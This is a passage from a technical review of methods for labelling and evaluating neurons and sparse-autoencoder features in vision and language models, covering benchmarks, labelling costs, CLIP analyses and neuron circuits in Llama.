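For the carton neuron, pictures of cats would score poorly because most of them contain no carton.

Kopf and colleagues checked the benchmark on output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. Across four networks, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels had 0.44 to 0.49. They then tested labels for neurons in the second-to-last layers of six networks. CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95. MILAN, which produced the draft labels in Achtibat and colleagues' border study, scored only 0.44 to 0.65. In a separate test on a ResNet18, Kopf and colleagues' implementation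 of FALCON also scored close to chance.

A correct label can still get a low score. MILAN often produces abstract labels such as "white areas", which an image generator may fail to draw properly. The generator may also be poor at drawing specialised subjects.

Bouanani and colleagues use the AUC and a simpler measure, Diffusion Mean Activation (DMA). DMA is the neuron's average activation on the generated pictures, as a percentage of its highest activation on any picture in the dataset.

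### Testing a label on real pictures

The alternative is to predict the neuron's activations on real photographs from its label. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, did this with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained to judge each image-text pair separately. SigLIP estimates how likely each photograph is to contain the labelled concept, and the label's score is the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's activations.

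They wanted a test that covers weak activations as well as strong ones. They switched off the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on the network's predictions. Of 50,000 photographs, the 100 that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of that channel's total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One channel responded most strongly to snow and skiing but also, more weakly, to dog-like animals, which a label based on its top photographs would miss.

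This test depends on SigLIP's accuracy. Oikarinen and Weng warn against testing labels with the model that assigned them, because the same error would then produce both the label and its high score. Using a different model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

The earlier example of a neuron for pets, from Oikarinen and colleagues, can be extended to compare the tests. Suppose the neuron's activation is 1 for pets and 0 for everything else. The dataset has two pictures each of dogs, cats, bears and cars. An image generator prompted with "animal" produces dogs, cats and bears equally often.

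| Label | Average activation on generated pictures | Top four pictures that match the label | Correlation over all eight pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 50% | 0.58 |
| Pet | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 0.67 | 100% | 0.58 |

Only the correlation identifies "pet" as the right label. Generated pictures can't be used to tell "dog" from "pet". A common test is to ask people whether the label matches the top pictures, but their answers can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". They would also accept "cat" for the carton neuron, since its top pictures do show cats.

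Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern on real neurons. They made correct labels too narrow by randomly removing half of the pictures counted as examples of the concept. The correlation fell for 99% of neurons, but the kind of AUC used in CoSy fell for only 53% and the mean activation difference for 60%. When they made the labels too broad, all three scores fell for over 99% of neurons.

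They had accurate labels for every picture in this experiment, so the correlation may be less reliable when a model such as SigLIP has to estimate the labels. They suggest combining generated pictures with a test on real ones.

The label "cat in carton" would be too narrow for the carton neuron if empty cartons also activate the neuron. Generated pictures of cats in cartons would still give this label a high score. DMA and AUC can therefore show that CSP avoids the label "cat", but not that its labels are broad enough.

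### Asking a vision-language model for labels

CSP needs a list of possible labels to choose from. Bouanani and colleagues tested whether contrast images also help a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and writes text, suggest better labels. In one condition, they gave versions of the model InternVL a grid of nine top pictures and asked for three shared concepts. In the other, the model also saw nine contrast images and had to name concepts missing from them.

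The units were 200 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a CLIP model. An average of 529 of the 600 suggested labels were unique with contrast images, compared with 390 without them. For one feature, the top pictures showed women in various settings, and the contrast images mostly showed men. The labels suggested with contrast images consistently referred to women, while those suggested without them included the activities in the pictures.

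More varied labels aren't necessarily more accurate. The correlation test is better evidence of accuracy. The score rose significantly for all but one of the InternVL models, and the largest increase was over 18%, for a version with 38 billion parameters.

### Choosing labels for ResNets and autoencoder features

To test CSP itself, Bouanani and colleagues labelled 200 units in each of four sets. Two sets were channels from a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101, and the other two were features from a Top-K and a standard sparse autoencoder, both trained on CLIP's activations. The Top-K autoencoder allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, while the standard one uses a penalty to keep activations sparse. Every method's labels came from the same list of class names. Linear Explanations, the labelling method from Oikarinen and Weng's paper, fits labels to the whole range of activations.

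| DMA (%) | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | Top-K features | Standard features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2 | 35.3 | 50.4 | 29.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 36.2 | 53.2 | 33.4 |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0 | 34.6 | 53.7 | 29.2 |
| CSP, strength 0.5 | 31.2 | 37.4 | 57.3 | 32.3 |
| CSP, strength 1 | 34.4 | 37.1 | 57.2 | 34.7 |

Full-strength CSP did better than all three older methods on every set, although its lead on the ResNet-101 was small. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers pooled all the units. CSP's score on the ResNet-50 rose steadily as they increased its strength. Subtracting the average contrast embedding from the average top embedding, a simpler use of the same pictures, gave only 28.4%, about the same as SemanticLens.

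CSP's advantage over SemanticLens was much smaller on the correlation test. The average correlation over the four sets was 0.233 for SemanticLens, 0.242 for full-strength CSP and 0.276 for Linear Explanations. Linear Explanations has an advantage here because it fits a neuron's activations in much the same way as the test measures them. A correlation of 0.242 means that a single label accounts for only about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activations.

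Some of the gain in DMA could therefore come from narrower labels. For one ResNet-50 channel, SemanticLens assigned the label "resort area", Linear Explanations assigned "palm" and CSP assigned "thatch palm". "Resort area" describes the setting, so CSP probably corrected an error. But if the channel responds to palms in general, "palm" is the better label, and DMA wouldn't necessarily reflect that.

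Adding InternVL's suggestions to the list of class names helped every method on average. Suggestions based on the top pictures alone raised DMA by about 8% relative to the original list, and suggestions that also used contrast images raised it by about 10%. Most of the benefit came from having more labels to choose from.

### Skin lesions

Bouanani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64 autoencoder features from a CLIP model trained on skin lesions, using 16 pairs of pictures per feature. No suitable image generator was available, so they reported only the correlation test, with a separate dermatology model as the judge. The original list contained just eight diagnoses, and GPT-5.2 suggested further labels.

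| Correlation (%) | Eight diagnoses | With labels from top pictures | With labels from top and contrast pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| CSP, strength 0.5 | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |
| CSP, strength 1 | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |

Full-strength CSP had the lowest score with the original list. Skin lesion images look so alike that the top pictures and their contrast images had an average similarity of 0.96, the same as in the elephant calculation. At that similarity, full subtraction leaves only 28% of the vector's original length.

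CSP at half strength scored highest once the list included labels based on contrast images. Its lead over CLIP-Dissect was 2.4 points, but each score has a standard error of over 2 points, so the order could change with other features. The best strength also differed between this experiment and the one with ordinary photographs, and Bouanani and colleagues have no general rule for choosing it. A user would have to try several values and test the labels on separate pictures.

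One example of a correction is a feature that several methods labelled "trichoscopic close-up", a type of magnified photograph. The contrast images were also of this type, and CSP instead labelled the feature "longitudinal nail streaks", which describes something on the patient's body. The study didn't include dermatologists, who would still have to judge whether such labels are useful.

### Would relevance have fixed the label?

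RelMax corrected a similar-looking error for VGG-16's watermark filter, but in that case the webs and whiskers themselves activated the filter. Cats don't activate the carton neuron and only happen to be in the same pictures as cartons.

If the carton neuron feeds straight into the output "carton" with a weight of 2, the basic LRP rule gives it a relevance of twice its activation on every picture. RelMax and ActMax then rank the pictures identically, and the pictures of cats in boxes stay at the top. RelMax could help if it computed relevance for the predicted class instead. The network might classify many of the cat pictures as "tabby cat", and the carton neuron probably has little or no positive relevance for that class. Those pictures would then drop down the ranking, so the neuron's label would depend on how the network classifies cats in boxes.

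Relevance would probably be more useful for masking. A CRP heatmap for the neuron should highlight the carton and not the cat, so blacking out everything else would remove most of the cat before the image reaches CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues avoided such masks because CLIP may handle them badly. The relevance weighting in *VITAL* is similarly meant to suppress background features that are active but irrelevant to the neuron.

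Nobody seems to have tested whether choosing examples by relevance leads to better labels in such cases. Bouanani and colleagues compared CSP with three labelling methods and two simpler ways of using contrast images, but not with examples chosen by relevance. Achtibat and colleagues compared the pictures that RelMax and ActMax select, but not labels derived from them. A direct test could label the same ResNet-50 channels from RelMax examples, masked pictures and contrast images, then score the labels on both generated and real photographs.

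## What it costs to label neurons

The alternative to labelling neurons automatically is to pay people to look at the pictures. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to describe units on a large scale, and published the rates they paid. They used the descriptions to train MILAN, a model that later drafted the labels for the border study.

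### Eight cents a description

Each worker saw the 15 images that activated a unit most, with the most active regions highlighted, and summarised in one sentence what those regions showed. A description took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08, or $9.60 an hour, above the US federal minimum wage. Workers needed a good record on the site and had to pass a short test on two units from VGG-16.

The resulting dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, covers 20,272 units from seven networks: four image classifiers, two image generators and a vision transformer trained without labels. Three people described each unit, which makes about 60,800 descriptions. At the published rates, that comes to about $4,900 and 507 hours of work.

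The three descriptions of a unit often differed. Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's embeddings and gives identical texts a score of 1. Each network's average was between 0.17 and 0.27. For one ResNet unit, the workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". All three may describe the same pictures correctly, but a search for "snake" would find only the last. A single person's description is therefore a weak standard for judging other labels.

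### The bill for a whole network

The last block of a ResNet50 has 2,048 channels. If three people describe each channel, that makes 6,144 descriptions, which cost about $492 and take about 51 hours. Many research groups could afford that. But a sparse autoencoder can have a million learned features, and at the same rates these would cost $240,000 and take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person.

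The actual cost would be higher because some answers are unusable. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) asked workers to rate several labels for a neuron and then pick the best one. They discarded an answer if the worker's pick was not among the labels that worker had rated highest. This removed 813 of 3,000 answers, or 27%. If a study pays for the discarded answers too, each usable one costs about 37% more.

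Labelling neurons costs even more in specialist subjects. Most crowd workers can describe fur, but few would recognise an atypical pigment network in a skin lesion. Dreyer and colleagues audited a layer of 512 neurons in a melanoma detector. Labelling that layer would take 1,536 descriptions, or 12.8 hours at 30 seconds each. Crowd workers would charge $123 for this. Dermatologists would charge $1,280 at an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, and they might well need more than 30 seconds for each description.

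### Checking a label can cost more than writing it

A worker can describe a unit after seeing 15 pictures, but the description may not fit the unit's weaker activations. The correlation test also covers weaker activations, but it requires knowing whether each picture in the dataset contains the labelled concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated that getting this information from three raters would cost about $600 for one unit and one label, 2,500 times the price of the three descriptions.

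Raters also make mistakes. In a trial with five neurons, they were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 out of 50,000 pictures showed the concept, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them but wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost by showing raters more of the pictures that affect the correlation most, mainly those that activate the unit strongly and probably contain the concept according to SigLIP. They then weighted the answers to correct for this uneven selection. This method needed about 30 times fewer answers to reach the same accuracy.

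They also replaced majority voting with Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare the concept is. If the concept appears in 1% of pictures and two of three raters see it in a given picture, the probability that it is there is only about 6%. If all three see it, the probability is about 75%. Using Bayes' rule reduced the number of ratings by a further factor of five.

Together, the two changes cut the cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. At $600 for each pair of a unit and a label, $108,000 covers 180 pairs, so the cheaper test costs about $4 a pair. That is still 17 times the price of three descriptions. The saving also depends on SigLIP, so raters will rarely see pictures in which it fails to recognise the concept.

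The study compared several labelling methods on two vision models. Linear Explanations did best overall, ahead of newer methods in which a language model writes the label.

### What each method needs from people

Network Dissection, one of the first automatic labelling methods, needs the most detailed annotation. It uses images with concepts marked pixel by pixel, and measures how well the region where a unit is active overlaps with the region marked for each concept:

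IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

If a unit is active on 60 pixels, a dog covers 80 and the two regions share 40, the score for "dog" is 40/100 = 0.4. The unit gets the concept with the highest score, so the method can't assign a concept that nobody marked.

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) needs a set of example pictures for each concept. It uses them to find the concept's direction in the network's activations, much as Pahde and colleagues did for rulers and band-aids. It then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class. This shows whether the class depends on the concept, but Dreyer and colleagues point out that it leaves out anything in the network that the user didn't think to test.

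MILAN needs a large number of descriptions, but only once. It learns from them how likely a person is to use a description d for a set of image regions E, and how likely a person is to use it for any unit at all. It then looks for the description with the highest score:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term favours specific descriptions over ones that would suit many units. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "splashes of water" has 0.06 and 0.001. The scores are −1.70 and −1.43, so MILAN chooses "splashes of water", although "animals" is the more likely description of the regions.

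On four networks that MILAN had not seen in training, its descriptions had BERTScores of 0.31 to 0.38 against human descriptions, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. MILAN's scores are higher than those between different people's descriptions, perhaps partly because it writes shorter and more typical phrases. It can still be badly wrong, as when it called one unit "noodle dishes" where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects".

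CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens need a list of words or phrases but no annotated pictures, because CLIP takes the annotators' place.

| Method | What people supply in advance | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Images with concepts marked pixel by pixel | Interpret units that match no marked concept |
| TCAV | A set of example pictures for each concept | Think of further concepts to test |
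| MILAN | About 60,800 descriptions, collected once | Check the output, especially on unfamiliar images |
| CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens | A list of words or phrases | Interpret units that match nothing on the list |
| CRP with RelMax | Nothing | Look at each unit's examples and interpret them |

The methods that need less preparation rely on work other people have already done, such as writing the text that accompanied CLIP's training pictures.

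### Labels from a language model

If the right word isn't on the list, a method that relies on the list can only choose the next best one. *LINE*, a method from Warsaw University of Technology, avoids this by having a language model suggest new labels and an image generator test them. It works on one unit at a time:

1. Score the 1,000 ImageNet class names on real photographs, and start a scoreboard with the five best names and five random ones.
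2. Show the scoreboard to Llama 3.1, a language model, and ask for a new label.
3. Generate five pictures of that label.
4. Run the network on the pictures, and use the unit's average activation as the label's score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds, then ask for one more label that sums up the best three.

The method chooses the label with the highest score. For one unit in a ResNet50 trained to recognise places, the starting labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round, the language model suggested "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and was chosen. The two rounds before the last were wasted because the model suggested "dumbbell" and "barbell" again. The chosen label doesn't explain why the unit responds to pool tables.

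The researchers compared *LINE* with three other methods on six combinations of network and training data, with 100 units each. Describe-and-Dissect, from Bai and colleagues' paper, uses a language model to summarise descriptions of image crops. The AUC is the CoSy benchmark score, which is based on generated pictures, and the correlation is based on real pictures.

| Method | AUC | Correlation |
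|---|---|---|
| *LINE* | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| *LINE* without the ten rounds | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

For 25% of the units, the language model supplied the winning label, which was not an ImageNet class name. The initial list of class names can also be much shorter. With only a random 10% of them, the AUC fell by at most 0.06, and the language model supplied up to 58% of the winning labels.

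The AUC somewhat exaggerates the advantage of *LINE* because the method and the benchmark used the same image generator. With a different generator, *LINE*'s AUC fell to 0.93, which was still the highest. A bug in Describe-and-Dissect's software also put it at a disadvantage on the two vision transformers.

The correlations are all very low, and the ten rounds raised the average only from 0.045 to 0.047. INVERT chose from the same class names and reached 0.024, so most of the improvement over INVERT came from testing the names on generated pictures rather than inventing new ones. Joining the three best labels with "and" helped much more, raising the correlation to 0.072. Using a single label may be the main limitation for many units.

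### Paying in computing time

*LINE* took 381 to 534 seconds per unit on data-centre graphics cards, depending on the network. In a detailed measurement on two ResNets, generating images took 88% of the time. Labelling 2,048 units would take 217 to 304 hours on one card, four to six times as long as people would need to describe them. *LINE* would be cheaper than the $492 for crowd workers only if the card cost less than about $1.60 to $2.30 an hour. Unlike the price for crowd workers, though, its time includes testing the labels.

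Labelling is much cheaper with text than with images. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to label autoencoder features from 40 short text passages each, and estimated the cost at $200 for a million features. That is 1/1,200 of the $240,000 for crowd workers, though the comparison is loose because these features come from language models.

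*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same pipeline on 540 features and reports spending about $50: $5 to write the labels and $45 to score them. Writing the labels cost 46 times as much per feature as Paulo and colleagues had estimated, perhaps because the language model was more expensive.

| Approach | Per unit | 2,048 units | 1 million units |
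|---|---|---|---|
| Three crowd descriptions | $0.24 | $492 | $240,000 |
| Language model, estimate by Paulo and colleagues | $0.0002 | $0.41 | $200 |
| Language model, bill for 540 features, labels only | $0.009 | $19 | $9,300 |
| The same bill, including scoring | $0.093 | $190 | $93,000 |
| *LINE*, time on one graphics card | 381–534 seconds | 217–304 hours | 106,000–148,000 hours |

Testing labels takes most of the money or time, whether machines or people do the labelling. It accounted for 90% of the cost of labelling the 540 features, and most of *LINE*'s running time goes to generating images to test its suggested labels. Automatic labels may therefore be very cheap only because nobody has tested them.

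### What SemanticLens leaves to people

Dreyer and colleagues describe SemanticLens as "operating without human input". It does embed and label the neurons automatically, but someone first has to choose the dataset, the second model and the list of concepts.

The audits required a good deal of human work. People listed valid concepts for 26 ImageNet classes, with about 390 entries in total. Covering all 1,000 classes the same way would take about 15,000 entries. The melanoma detector needed separate lists.

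People also inspected the neurons that matched nothing on the list, as they did for "Ox". This work still grows with the size of the network. If 5% of a million features matched nothing, describing those 50,000 at the crowd rates would cost $12,000 and take 1,250 hours. Sorting them by relevance first, as Dreyer and colleagues do, makes the task smaller.

Deciding what counts as a fault is harder to automate, because it depends on what the network is for, and a similarity score can't settle that. Dreyer and colleagues accept wheels as a valid feature for recognising a sports car but not an ox. They also consider it legitimate in principle for a network to have separate neurons for different groups of people, but the "dark skin" neuron became a concern because the network used it to recognise steel drums.

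SemanticLens mostly replaces work on each neuron with work on each requirement. This is worthwhile for a large network with a few well-understood classes, but less so for a small network in an unfamiliar field, where writing the list of requirements may take longer than looking through the neurons.

Hernandez and colleagues used automatic labels in a similar way to check whether networks trained on ImageNet pictures with blurred faces still had units that respond to faces. They searched MILAN's descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then inspected every match by hand. They found 142 face units in these networks, compared with 213 in networks trained on the ordinary pictures. The search saved them from looking at all the units, but it would have missed any face unit that MILAN described in other words.

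Even imperfect labels can help repair a network. In another experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on pictures, half of which had the class name written in a corner. Its accuracy was 69.9% on pictures without misleading text, but 58.8% on pictures with a random class name in the corner. They used MILAN's descriptions to identify 300 text units among the 1,024 they examined, and deleting 13 of these raised the accuracy by 4.9 points. However, they used test pictures with misleading text to decide when to stop deleting. When they decided without such pictures, the gain was 3.1 points.

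### Errors that more answers don't fix

Crowd workers make many mistakes, but asking more people helps if their mistakes are independent. Running the same model again doesn't help if it repeats its mistakes. Disagreement between people is also useful because it can show that a unit is hard to interpret. A method that returns one label hides this difficulty, and *LINE* warns that auditors may become too confident as a result.

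Someone has to choose which examples to base the labels on. This choice affects every label, so it can also cause consistent errors. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific but often failed to describe the weaker ones. Labels based on examples from the whole range of activations were sometimes too broad to be informative.

Each model that a method adds can introduce errors. *LINE*, like the CoSy benchmark, has trouble with labels that an image generator can't draw. The ImageNet class names also influence which labels the language model suggests, so the method may overlook specialised subjects and minority groups. In a test on five features linked to the class "seat belt", *LINE* labelled three "car mirror".

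The researchers recommend that auditors look at the scores of all the candidate labels, not just the top one. Where safety or fairness is at stake, they also recommend human review and experiments that remove the labelled object from a picture. They tried such experiments with an image-editing model. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation to almost zero, which supports those labels. In other pictures, the editing model failed to remove the object or also changed something else, so a person still had to inspect the results.

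## Extending the approach to transformers, language models and DNA

Most of the networks examined so far are convolutional image classifiers. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many versions of CLIP, multiply signals together, which the basic LRP rule does not cover. Their neurons are also often polysemantic. DNA raises another problem, because a person may be unable to tell what a reference example shows.

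### Dividing relevance between two factors

A transformer breaks its input into tokens, which are small patches of an image, or words and parts of words in a text. Its attention layers pass information between tokens by giving each token a weighted sum of values from other tokens. The network calculates new weights for each input.

Suppose a token receives two values, 4 and 8, with attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted sum is 3 + 2 = 5. If the weights were fixed, LRP would assign 3 to the first value and 2 to the second. But the weight of 0.75 also depends on the input, so part of the 3 should arguably be assigned to it. Multiplying each factor by its gradient would assign the full 3 to both the weight and the value. Doing this for both products doubles the total from 5 to 10, which breaks conservation.

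One solution is to give each factor half, or 1.5. AttnLRP (Achtibat and other members of the Berlin group, 2024), an extension of LRP to transformers, uses this "half rule". Another solution is to treat the attention weight as a constant and assign all 3 to the value, much as Heydari and colleagues did with the gates in PIDNet. The explanation then can't show why the network attended to one token more than another. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold attention weights constant and use the half rule for other products.

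### Sparse autoencoders

A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons if only a few concepts are present at a time. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents fur as (1, 0), water as (0, 1) and wheels as (0.6, 0.8). A picture of wheels might then produce the activations (1.2, 1.6), even though neither neuron represents wheels on its own.

A sparse autoencoder learns a longer list of directions and describes each activation vector x as a combination of them:

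x = Σ_i a_i v_i + b + ε

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is its activation, b is a constant vector and ε is the part the autoencoder does not reproduce. In the example, both "1.2 × fur + 1.6 × water" and "2 × wheels" fit perfectly, but training favours "2 × wheels" because it has fewer active features.

The features then replace neurons as the units to explain. However, a feature can still be polysemantic, and the error ε may contain something the network uses.

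### Explaining CLIP's own decisions

In earlier sections, researchers used CLIP to describe the units of other networks. *From What to How*, by several of the SemanticLens researchers, explains CLIP itself. They trained autoencoders with 30,000 features on the last layer of several CLIP image encoders and allowed only 64 features to be active for each image. They labelled the features as in SemanticLens, using a second CLIP model, Mobile-CLIP.

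CLIP's output for a picture and a text is the cosine similarity y of their embeddings. The relevance of feature j estimates how much y would fall if the feature's activation were zero:

R_j = a_j × ∂y/∂a_j

If we leave out CLIP's final normalisation and projection steps, and each v_j has length 1, this becomes:

R_j = (a_j / ‖x‖) × [cos(v_j, t) − y × cos(v_j, x)]

Here t is the text's embedding. Suppose the embedding of "bird" is (1, 0) and that of "branch" is (0, 1), and a picture activates "bird" by 3 and "branch" by 4. The picture's embedding is then (3, 4), and its similarity to the query "bird" is 0.6.

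| Feature | Alignment with the query | Relevance | Actual effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 0.384 | Similarity falls by 0.6 |
| Branch | 0 | −0.384 | Similarity rises by 0.4 |

Logit Lens, a popular alternative, uses only the alignment, so it would treat the branch as neutral. The relevance score correctly counts the branch as evidence against "bird", because the branch pulls the picture's embedding away from the query. However, the estimate for the bird is too low because a gradient describes only small changes.

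These scores also differ from LRP's in that they add up to zero, not to the output. Doubling every activation leaves the cosine similarity unchanged, so the scores must cancel out and can't be read as shares of that similarity.

The researchers tested the scores by removing features in order of relevance, and by starting with none and adding them back in the same order. Relevance did better than alignment alone in both tests. Activation alone was a poor guide. In two of the larger models, some of the most active features contributed nothing to the output or even counteracted it, which is the problem RelMax was designed to avoid.

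### What CLIP relied on

To find unexpected dependencies, the researchers measured each feature's usual relevance on labelled ImageNet pictures of a class. They then looked for pictures of other things that CLIP matched strongly to the class name, and flagged features whose relevance in those pictures was more than three standard deviations above the usual level.

People reviewed the flagged features and sorted the failures into four groups. The researchers also measured how much better CLIP separated true pictures of the class from the misleading ones when given fuller class names and templates such as "an image of a …".

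| Cause | Cases | Change in AUC with fuller prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Text in the picture | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 | −0.005 |

Two thirds of the 232 cases involved the wording of the query. For example, a search for "crane" matches both birds and machines. A fuller name can fix that, but not a spurious correlation between things in the pictures. Simple classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings handled ambiguous names and written text much better, but relied more on spurious correlations.

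The researchers also applied their method to a CLIP model for skin lesions, with a simple melanoma classifier trained on its embeddings. Two of the most relevant features responded to red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the test images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, so red made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma.

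To repair it, they shifted the training embeddings by random amounts along the direction for red. The added red then lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. As with the retrained VGG-16 detector, making the artefact uninformative during training worked well, but this time it required no image editing.

### When CLIP judges CLIP

The researchers acknowledge that Mobile-CLIP may share the faults of the models whose features it labels. Such faults could affect the labels, but not the relevance scores, which come from the model under study, or the failures in the table, which people identified.

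A separate search for hidden concepts is more vulnerable to errors by Mobile-CLIP, which was used to judge whether a feature's pictures matched any of the ImageNet-21k class names. The search looked for strongly activating features without a match, and found features for clip art, game renderings and US states, among others. If Mobile-CLIP also confused watermarks with some ordinary object, a watermark feature would get a plausible label and this search would miss it.

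The researchers also used Mobile-CLIP to measure the features' clarity. Most of the 17,455 features they analysed in one model had low clarity, but the pictures for such a feature may share something that Mobile-CLIP barely represents.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, make use of such a case. They wanted to find the parts of CLIP that respond to written words, because a picture of a cat with the word "Goose" on it can make CLIP answer "goose". An attention layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads. The researchers gave each head in the last fifth of the network its own sparse features and scored the heads in two ways:

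- **Clarity:** Pictures that share only a word look very different, so features for written words tend to have low clarity.
- **Text attribution:** The researchers added text to pictures at known positions and measured how much the text patches supported each feature. If the average support is 0.06 for text patches and 0.02 for the others, the score is 0.06 / 0.08 = 0.75.

The clarity score uses CLIP to evaluate CLIP, and it assumes that the embeddings reflect objects more than words. CLIP's mistake with the goose shows that this is sometimes false. Text attribution doesn't need this assumption because it uses the known positions of the text. The two scores largely agreed on which heads respond to words, especially in the last layers.

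The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues stopped these heads from passing information from the image patches to the token that CLIP uses for its final embedding. The table shows how often CLIP named the object correctly, averaged over five models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are sets of pictures with misleading text. Dyslexify is an earlier method that uses labelled pictures to choose heads.

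| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

Suppressing the heads picked out by the clarity score raised accuracy by 37 points on one set and lowered it by only one point on ordinary pictures, which would be unlikely if those heads were unrelated. This result avoids the circularity because no second model has to judge it. In a milder version, the researchers suppressed a head only when its output was unusually strong, which reduced the average loss on ordinary pictures to 0.2 or 0.3 points but gave up some of the protection.

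### Small circuits of neurons in a language model

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders for language models because they consider the neurons too hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues questioned whether the autoencoders are necessary for tracing circuits, the small parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour.

The researchers studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, it should score "does" higher than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". Suppose the gap between the two scores is 4 points normally and zero when every neuron is set to its average activation. If the gap is 3.6 when only the neurons outside a circuit are set to their averages, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which would leave no gap if the circuit were complete.

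Earlier work had often measured the layer's output, after the network has mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers then replaced Integrated Gradients with RelP, a form of LRP:

relevance = (activation − activation on the contrasting sentence) × gradient

The contrasting sentence uses the other grammatical number, such as "The athletes that the managers like". The gradient is computed on a version of the network that uses the frozen weights and the half rule described above. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients needed ten in this study. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which closed the gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

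A small circuit can still be hard to read because its neurons may be polysemantic. To test this, Arora and colleagues asked a chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using RelP, they found 257 highly relevant neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer for every group except "state". For instance, suppressing the "Texas" neurons produced capitals of other states.

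The interventions support the descriptions of these neurons but provide little evidence about the other 234. The descriptions came from earlier work by Transluce, a research organisation, which based them on texts that strongly activate each neuron. A language model wrote 20 candidates per neuron, and Transluce kept the one from which another model could best predict the neuron's activations. The neurons were therefore selected by relevance and the reference texts by activation, as in SemanticLens.

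In a follow-up, *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used relevance for the descriptions. For each group of neurons, they calculated which words in the prompt raised its activation and which possible next words it supported. This can reveal influences that the text around the activating word doesn't show. Outside the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to explain why a neuron was active.

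An expert and a language model then described eight groups from the Dallas circuit, and another model predicted the relevance scores from each description. For the effects of prompt words, the average correlation was 0.779 with the expert's descriptions and 0.774 with the language model's. For effects on the next word, it was 0.648 with the expert's and 0.812 with the language model's. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the language model, because the researchers used its best description out of 20.

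### What activates a feature and what it does

Language models offer a more direct way to describe what a unit does, because their outputs are words. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on texts about business competition and makes words about war more likely. Its role makes sense only when we combine the two, as in "trade war".

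They compared three sources for descriptions:

- **MaxAct** uses the texts that activate the feature most, like ActMax.
- **VocabProj** uses the words that the feature's direction supports most, calculated directly from the model's weights.
- **TokenChange** amplifies the feature on random texts and uses the words whose scores change most.

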